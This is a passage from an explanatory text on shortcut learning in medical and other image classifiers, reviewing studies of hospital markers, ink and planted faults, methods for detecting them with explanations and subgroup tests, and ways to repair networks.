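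The researchers scored the network by AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. The AUC was 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It was also lower when the researchers tested Mount Sinai and the NIH separately, at 0.805 and 0.733, even though the network had trained on X-rays from both.

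The mixture was easier because the hospital itself gave away much of the answer. In the whole collection, 91.5% of the pneumonia cases at the two hospitals came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Imagine a program that ignores the patient's lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. If ties count as half, its AUC is

(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

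Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test images and got 0.861. The rule uses no signs of pneumonia, yet it scored higher than the trained network did at either hospital alone.

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on or beside the patient to mark left and right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

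These heat maps came from the network that named the hospital, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token. Better evidence comes from a controlled change to the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia. Only the way these cases were divided between the hospitals differed:

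| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana.

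It is less certain that the shortcut made the network worse at recognising pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 cases, so its figures are imprecise, and the 95% intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital, which had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756. The labels also came from different procedures, and Mount Sinai's counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The experiments show most clearly that the figure of 0.931 overstated how well the network would work elsewhere.

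The problem can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files had their brightness values inverted.

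Some shortcuts might even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It would do well wherever doctors follow this practice, but could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal this problem.

### COVID-19 networks that used markers on the X-ray

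Early in the pandemic, many developers trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images from the NIH. They trained DenseNet-121 networks and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

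The networks did well on new images from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. When the researchers trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first collection, performance also fell. This surprised them, because the positive and negative images in the Spanish collection came from the same region.

A poor result at another hospital can have other causes, so the researchers tested some of these. The performance of simpler networks dropped just as much. The published images might also have shown unusually obvious cases. To test this, the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, but the gap remained.

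To find out which cues the networks were using, the researchers made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the brightness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed the left and right markers too.

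Finally, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The positive image's value fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and the negative image's rose by 13.85, which multiplies them by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

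P = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random patches and r is how many had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, P was 0.001, so no random patch had a larger effect. For the negative image it was 0.005, which means that four did. A similar test on the position of the shoulders raised the log odds by 6.57, more than all but four of the random patches.

The Spanish X-rays showed that something was wrong, the heat maps and the generator suggested which cues were responsible, and the swaps showed that those cues could change the network's answer. The random patches matter because any pasted square might disturb a network. The large changes in odds come from individual images, though, so they don't measure how much of the overall accuracy depended on the markers.

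DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the networks' remaining performance on the Spanish images did not come entirely from signs of disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both sources, and in both, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. A network could therefore pass a test at another hospital because the same shortcut worked there too.

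### Ink on photographs of skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this ink affected a convolutional network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved for sale in Europe as a medical device.

The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas before and after adding the ink, so the lesion was the same in both pictures. They then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink:

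| Images | Melanomas recognised, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms because it pushed many benign moles above the fixed cut-off that a clinic uses. The AUC alone would have made the problem look minor. It fell only slightly because the ink also raised the scores of melanomas, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most benign moles.

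The researchers found this fault by making a controlled change to the images, and gradient heat maps supported the finding by highlighting the ink. They suspect that many melanomas in the training images had been marked, but they couldn't confirm this from the test. Cropping also removed more than the ink, and the cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked originals. Something else around the moles may also have misled the network, or the lesion may have been easier to classify when it filled the picture.

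In a follow-up study, Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues added the kind of scale bars that some cameras print on images. Four types of bar significantly lowered the share of benign moles classified correctly, to between 0% and 43.9%. Two also lowered the AUC from 0.953 to between 0.520 and 0.848. At 0.520, the network could hardly distinguish melanomas from benign moles at any cut-off.

### Knee X-rays that "predicted" beer drinking

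Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained convolutional networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. They chose a task at which success would be absurd, whereas researchers in other cases had to discover that a plausible result was wrong. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 63% of the time for beans and 73% for beer. The results were statistically significant, which matters because an accuracy of 63% means little if nearly 63% of the patients give the same answer.

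The X-rays came from a study of arthritis with more than 25,000 images. Networks could also predict the patient's sex from them with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. Any of these might be related to diet. Suppose 70% of the men in a study drink beer and 70% of the women avoid it. A network that recognises sex with 98.7% accuracy and guesses that men drink beer and women don't would be right 0.987 × 0.7 + 0.013 × 0.3 = 69.5% of the time, without detecting any effect of beer on the knee.

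The relationship between patients' sex and beer drinking could be real, so the prediction might hold at other clinics, but that wouldn't show that drinking beer leaves a visible trace in the knee. Finding the fault didn't require a heat map, because the question had no sensible medical answer. Developers could use an absurd task like this as a warning. If a network can predict bean-eating from a dataset, then its success at predicting a disease from the same images needs further evidence.

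Removing one cue may not be enough. Hill told ZME Science that when the team stopped a network from learning one of these properties, the network learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

### Testing within subgroups

If developers suspect that a network relies on a particular cue, they can test it on patients who all share that cue. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* reports that Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) did this for programs that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images. Their study at the University of Warwick covered more than 8,000 samples of breast, bowel, lung and womb cancer.

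One target was a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a program could predict the mutation by detecting MSI. In an invented group of 100 tumours, the two might be related like this:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 40 | 10 |
| No MSI | 5 | 45 |

A program that detects only MSI would be right for 85 of the 100 tumours, with an AUC of 0.85. But within each group of 50, with or without MSI, it would give every tumour the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5. A program that recognised the mutation itself could still tell mutated tumours from unmutated ones within each group.

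The Warwick researchers found that accuracy fell substantially when they tested programs only on tumours with MSI, or only on high-grade breast cancers. For some tasks, the programs were just over 80% accurate. Tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, gave about 75% accuracy, so the programs added much less than their accuracy suggested.

Subgroup tests need neither the network's weights nor images from another hospital, but someone has to suspect the right cue and have a record of it for every patient. Small groups give imprecise results. Accuracy may also fall because tumours of the same grade look more alike, even if the network did not rely on the cue.

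### Checking the images before training

Developers can look for some shortcuts before training a network. A property of the images is a risk if it is related to the label and a network can detect it. In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital met both conditions. Pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, and a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. A table of diagnoses by hospital would have revealed the difference in pneumonia rates without any training.

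*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) applies this idea to collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Its "detectives" are networks that each test for a particular shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, that property could serve as a shortcut. The detectives found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

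Such checks can also help people choose which images to examine. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, a free set of programs that summarises a large collection of X-rays and selects some for manual review. It is meant to reveal problems such as text on the images or differences in patient positioning early enough for developers to correct the collection or allow for the differences during training.

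An audit takes less work than finding out after training that a network has failed, but it shows which shortcuts are available, not which ones a network will use. It can also miss properties that nobody thought to measure. A check of sharpness and contrast would not have found the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, and a check of the original aeroplane photographs would not have found the padding, which the software added later.

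## Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

In all the cases above, somebody found the shortcut, so those cases can't show how often people have made heat maps of a faulty network, noticed nothing and put the network to use. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in a network. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often an explanation method, or a person using one, finds it.

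Discovering that a network relies on an unsuspected cue is much harder than confirming a suspicion. Someone who suspects that network B recognises ferries by the water can take a photograph of a bus on a quay, make a heat map for the label "ferry" and check whether it highlights the harbour. Someone who doesn't suspect this may look only at photographs of buses away from water, where the heat map has no water to highlight. Many experiments have tested only whether people can confirm a cue they already suspect.

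### A white square in the corner

For a small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written with an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trained a convolutional network on 600 photographs from CIFAR-10 to tell cats from cars. He then trained a second network on the same photographs, after adding a white 5 × 5 pixel square to the top left corner of every car photograph.

| Network | Accuracy without the square | Accuracy with the square |
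|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| With the planted shortcut | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The second network relies on the square. Birchfield then checked how often the brightest point of a heat map fell inside the square's 25 pixels, which make up 2.4% of the image. This never happened for the ordinary network, even when the square was present, but it happened in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps for the network with the shortcut.

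When Birchfield removed the square, the brightest point still fell in the empty corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. Someone who saw many maps highlighting an empty corner would probably become suspicious, so Grad-CAM might have revealed the shortcut here. But the cue was strong and always in the same place, and Birchfield knew where to look. He concludes that such tools can expose a shortcut only if you know to check for it.

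### Four faults and 54 testers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault and tested 15 ways of making heat maps.

For the first fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures sorted skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heat maps showed that it relied on them. The researchers used SSIM, the visual similarity measure described earlier, to compare the heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the background. Maps from 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero.

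The maps were much less useful for the other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, the map for one of these images looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). When they randomised the weights of the upper layers, guided backpropagation failed as it had in the earlier randomisation tests, and so did several related methods.

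The last fault was giving a network images unlike those it was trained on, such as a picture of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing. For most methods, though, the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders. A person would see the outline of a shirt in both maps and miss the difference.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling programs that recognise dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the network's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for a sound network were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network trained with wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1.

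The testers hardly needed the maps to reject the network with wrong labels. Most cited its incorrect predictions, and they rejected the networks with random weights or unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. A network that relies on the background is harder to catch this way because it usually gives the right answer when the background is typical. The one they tested received median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and some testers still recommended it. Most had noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but this convinced them less than a wrong label did.

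The testers may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are familiar. People who can't judge the answer themselves, as with most medical images, might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also be less able to tell whether a map highlighted the right place.

### What if nobody mentions the shortcut?

In 2020 the researchers tested the maps on images that contained the planted background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the user does not know what the cue is and may have no image that contains it.

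They used hand X-rays to estimate bone age, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and measured how much each relied on the cue:

score = (images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added) / (images the network first put in another class)

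If a network puts 150 X-rays outside the age group linked to the tag, and adding the tag moves 135 of them into that group, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared heat maps in three ways. For a known cue, they ran the faulty network on images containing the cue and compared its maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. For an unknown cue, they ran a faulty and a sound network on clean images and compared the two sets of maps. If these are alike, the user can't detect the fault from them. To check for false alarms, they ran both networks on images containing the cue. If those maps are alike, the user may wrongly suspect the sound network.

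These are the SSIM scores for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: match with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: faulty and sound, clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: faulty and sound, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: match with the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
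| Blur: faulty and sound, clean images | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: faulty and sound, blurred images | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but none worked well for the blur. The maps also highlighted tags that a sound network did not use, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network depends on it. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps matched the ideal map for a faulty network slightly better (0.76) than the faulty network's own maps did (0.71).

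Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps do not reveal an unknown cue. Their scores on clean images support this best for guided backpropagation, which produced similar maps for the two networks. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which the researchers classify as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a difference is useful only if it looks suspicious. Two sound networks trained from different random weights might also produce maps that differ this much, so interpreting the scores would require that comparison.

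### Concepts and influential training images

The 2022 study tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, measures whether a class score rises when the activations move in the direction of a concept:

S = ∇s · v

Here ∇s is the gradient of the class score with respect to a layer's activations, and v is the concept activation vector described earlier. If ∇s is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so strengthening the concept in the activations would raise the score.

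TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV can therefore reveal a network's reliance on a visible cue only if someone thinks to test for that cue.

A program could propose the concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step of such a method, it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

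The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how the loss on a test image would change if a training image had more weight:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. If the test image has a hospital tag and the most influential training images have one too, the user might notice the connection. But the user has to choose a tagged test image first.

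A common quality check for these rankings made the faulty network look better. The check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. All the tagged training images belong to the same class, so a network that matches images by their tags also appears to match them by class.

Finally, 200 people rated networks on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them about the possible cues and left the others uninformed. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The median ratings were:

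| Explanation shown | Sound, uninformed | Faulty, uninformed | Sound, informed | Faulty, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only one informed group did, the one using TCAV. Still, SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have helped uninformed participants slightly. Those who saw these explanations rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, whereas those who saw only predictions gave both networks a 4. A rating of 3 might make a careful company investigate further, but it would not stop a release by itself.

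### Do the explanations contain signs that people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even if people don't see it. They replaced the human tester with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network that produced it was faulty or sound.

For each type of cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks, each from different starting weights. They trained the classifier on the explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

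The idea comes from information theory. If faulty and sound networks are equally common, a person who sees no explanation lacks one bit of information about which kind they have. For the best possible classifier, the average cross-entropy loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A classifier that is always 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, has a loss of 0.47, so the explanations supply 0.53 bits. Real classifiers are seldom good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

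Their score applies to any kind of explanation, while the 2022 study had used SSIM for heat maps and statistical tests for other explanations. To show how hard SSIM scores are to interpret, they invented heat maps for a simple task. Ideal maps, which highlighted the cue exactly when they should, had an SSIM of 1.000 with the correct map, while maps of pure noise had an SSIM of 0.965. On the new score, the ideal maps reached 0.823 and the noise 0.512.

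This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who had found an SSIM near zero for random images. The scale of the numbers may explain it. One part of the SSIM formula is

(2σₓᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C)

where σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two maps, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and C is a small constant, often 0.0009. For unrelated noise the covariance is about 0. If both variances are 1, the result is 0.0004, but if both are 0.00001, it is 0.98. Faint noise can therefore look like an excellent match.

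Cardozo and colleagues then tested real explanations from networks that named simple shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image:

| Images and cue | Heat maps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
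| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. The classifier even succeeded on clean images from classes that had never contained the cue. On these images, its accuracy was 98% to 100% for heat maps of the 3D shapes, although a person could see nothing unusual in them, but only 59% to 69% for those of the flat shapes.

These results show that the heat maps contained signs of the fault, but not that a developer could have discovered it. The classifier had seen explanations from 70 networks with the same planted cue, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong has no such examples. A better test of discovery would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on noise. If it still recognised the faulty networks, developers could train a classifier on many planted faults and use it to look for new ones.

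### Searching for a hidden trigger

A heat map explains an existing image, so it can't highlight a cue that none of the available images contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether generated images, like the optimised pictures of units described earlier, help people identify trojans. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong label.

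Researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by altering a tiny share of the training images, for example one in every 3,000 for each patch. This lowered the network's overall accuracy by only 2.9 points.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted on the image | A smiley face makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes any photograph "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
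| Object in the photograph | A fork makes the photograph a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Before turning to the image generators, Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on an easier task. The image already contained the patch, and the map only had to highlight it. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine tools that generate images without being given an example of the trigger. For each trojan, each tool produced 100 images meant to cause the wrong label, and the researchers kept the best ten. Participants looked at these and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. There were 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

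| Tool | How it makes the images | How well people did |
|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Adjusts an image generator until its patches cause the wrong label | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds real images that activate the network much as those patches do | Among the best |
| Feature visualisation of the output unit, drawn by a small network | Maximises the score of the wrong label | Among the best |
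| Feature visualisation of inner units, drawn the same way | Maximises ten units that contribute to the wrong label | Worse than with the output unit |
| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch directly | Between the best and worst |
| Feature visualisation built from waves, for output or inner units | Adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel | No convincing success |
| TABOR | Looks for a small change that causes the wrong label | No convincing success |

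No tool helped people find the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. People who saw images from all nine tools did best overall, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. It was hard to predict which tool would work for a particular trigger, so Casper and colleagues recommend using several.

This task is closer to discovery than the heat-map tests, since nobody supplied an image of the trigger. But the tools were run with the wrong label already known, whereas a developer would have to search all 1,000 labels. The participants also only had to pick the right answer from eight options. Networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, which Casper and colleagues say may make them easier to find than real faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that results from such tests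 might not carry over to real situations.

Experiments with human participants are expensive, so the researchers tried using CLIP to choose among the options instead. It did worse than people and was less consistent. Experts can also prefer an explanation that scores lower on automatic measures. According to The New Indian Express, a 2026 study from a research institute in Hyderabad tested heat maps from four vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on chest X-rays. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped better with the regions radiologists had marked, but two radiologists preferred those of another model, MedGemma. The Hyderabad researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful because doctors also examine the area around an abnormality.

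### Testing a suspicion when the cue is invisible

A developer may suspect that a network uses a patient's sex but not know which part of the image reveals it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for this situation. It compares three networks: the one under examination, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the suspected property.

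OSCAR makes heat maps for all three networks, divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It takes each region's median rank across the test images, which gives one ranking per network. If the examined network (T) ranks regions much as the sex network (S) does, it may be using the same cues. But both may simply highlight the middle of the image, as the balanced network (B) would too. OSCAR removes this shared pattern with a partial correlation, which one can write as

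ρ = (ρTS − ρTB ρSB) / √((1 − ρTB²)(1 − ρSB²))

Suppose that T and S have a correlation of 0.64. If each also has a correlation of 0.8 with B, the partial correlation between T and S, controlling for B, is 0, because their similarity to B accounts for all of their similarity to each other. If each has a correlation of only 0.2 with B, the partial correlation is 0.63, and the shared pattern needs another explanation.

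Achara and colleagues planted links between sex and the label in photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the faces training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women, and 4,975 of the other 5,000 were men. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. As they added more blond men and dark-haired women, the correlation for faces fell and eventually became negative. The correlation for chest X-rays fell towards zero.

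To check that the regions mattered, they also reduced the influence of regions linked to sex in the network's computations and increased that of regions linked to hair colour. In a ResNet-50, accuracy for the worst-performing group, such as blond men, rose from 21% to 75%. Shuffling the same adjustments among the regions left it at 21% on average. In the chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst group rose only from 26% to 30% in ResNet-50 and fell slightly in InceptionV3, so it is much less certain that the regions mattered there.

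OSCAR can find a cue that no person can see, but someone must first suspect the property involved and have a label for it on every training image. With the same labels, a developer could find the fault without heat maps by comparing accuracy across groups. OSCAR also shows where the cue may be, but it requires images that line up with one another and two more networks to train.

### Predicting failures without naming the cause

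In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a network would fail without specifying possible causes in advance. Their networks outline tumours in medical scans, and they counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the correct one. The networks are vision transformers, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks.

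The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of each network, with 1,536 features per layer. When the network failed, fewer features were active, and they were weaker on average. A feature that matched tumours responded strongly in one successful case but hardly at all in a failed one. Features for the surrounding parts of the prostate were active in both cases.

They then trained a classifier on one collection of prostate scans to predict failures from all the features together, and tested it on 158 scans from another collection. Its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for measures based on the network's confidence in its output. The features were more informative about failures than the confidence measures, but the classifier was far from reliable. Even so, it could help a hospital decide which outlines a doctor should check first. Running the full system increased the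 processing time for each image by about 40%.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds features that accompany failures, not ones that cause them. The classifier also needs labelled examples of past failures. If a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital tag that activates its features as strongly as a real tumour would, the activations might look like those of a success, and the classifier would then give no warning.

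## Can a network be repaired once the fault is known?

Once developers know that a network relies on a shortcut, they can collect better images and retrain it from scratch. This isn't always practical, because training may be expensive or the original images may no longer be available. Researchers have also developed repairs for networks that are already trained. These repairs include penalising reliance on a marked region of the image, removing the shortcut from the network's activations, and retraining only the last layer.

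Ordinary test images usually contain the shortcut too, so a good repair may lower test accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the network handles worst. Network B from the first chapter is 95% accurate overall, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every ferry in dry dock wrong.

### Changing the training images

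The simplest change is to delete the images that contain the cue. But Anders, Weber and colleagues point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) that this also deletes everything useful in those images. Deleting the horse photographs with a copyright tag, for example, would remove about a fifth of the horses.

Balancing the training data removes the correlation between the cue and the label while leaving the cue in the images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The smallest of the four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, has only 56 images, so cutting every group to that size would leave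 224.

Because the images are composites, the researchers could generate a balanced version instead. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 73.8% when 95% of the backgrounds matched and 38.4% when all of them did. With real photographs, someone would have to find the unusual cases.

A third option is to alter the cue in copies of the images. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues tested this in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), using small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A small fully connected network classified 97% of the training pictures correctly but only 48% of the test pictures.

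They then added copies of each training picture with the same label and a random shade. One copy per picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. With one copy, half of the training pictures still have an informative patch, whereas with three only a quarter do.

This repair requires knowing where the cue is in each image. In the researchers' design, an explanation highlights the parts of the image that influenced the answer, and a person marks the ones that shouldn't matter. But in the experiment, a simulated user did the marking without mistakes, so the experiment tested the repair but not whether people would notice the cue.

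Anders and colleagues found cues by clustering heat maps of ImageNet photographs. They copied these cues onto images of other classes and used the altered images to continue training a VGG-16 on 100 classes. One cue was Chinese characters printed across photographs of cartons. On images with these characters, the repaired network was clearly more accurate than a network given the same extra training without the copies. The two networks were almost equally accurate on images with another cue, a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, but neither had depended on it much.

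### Penalising reliance on a marked region

Instead of changing the images, one can change the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty when the output is sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. For one image, the loss is

L = −ln p + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ ∂(Σₖ ln pₖ)/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ w²

Here p is the probability of the true label, and pₖ is the probability of class k. The mask A is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for all others. The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises reliance on pixels where A is 1, and the third is a common penalty on large weights.

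In the earlier example of horses and copyright tags, the score was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ came from the tag. The gradient in the penalty is (1 − 2p)w₂ for the tag. If p is 0.9 and w₂ is 2, the squared gradient is 2.56. If w₂ falls to 0.5 and w₁ rises enough to keep p at 0.9, the prediction is unchanged but the squared gradient falls to 0.16.

Developers can't choose λ₁ by validation accuracy, because the validation images usually contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels, and its predictions are no better than guessing.

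They tested the loss on handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading grey patch. A fully connected network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. When they masked the patches during training, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on ordinary digits.

Schramowski and colleagues applied the idea to convolutional networks that detect a fungal disease in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient gel and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths beyond visible light. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for the two classes, was 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task.

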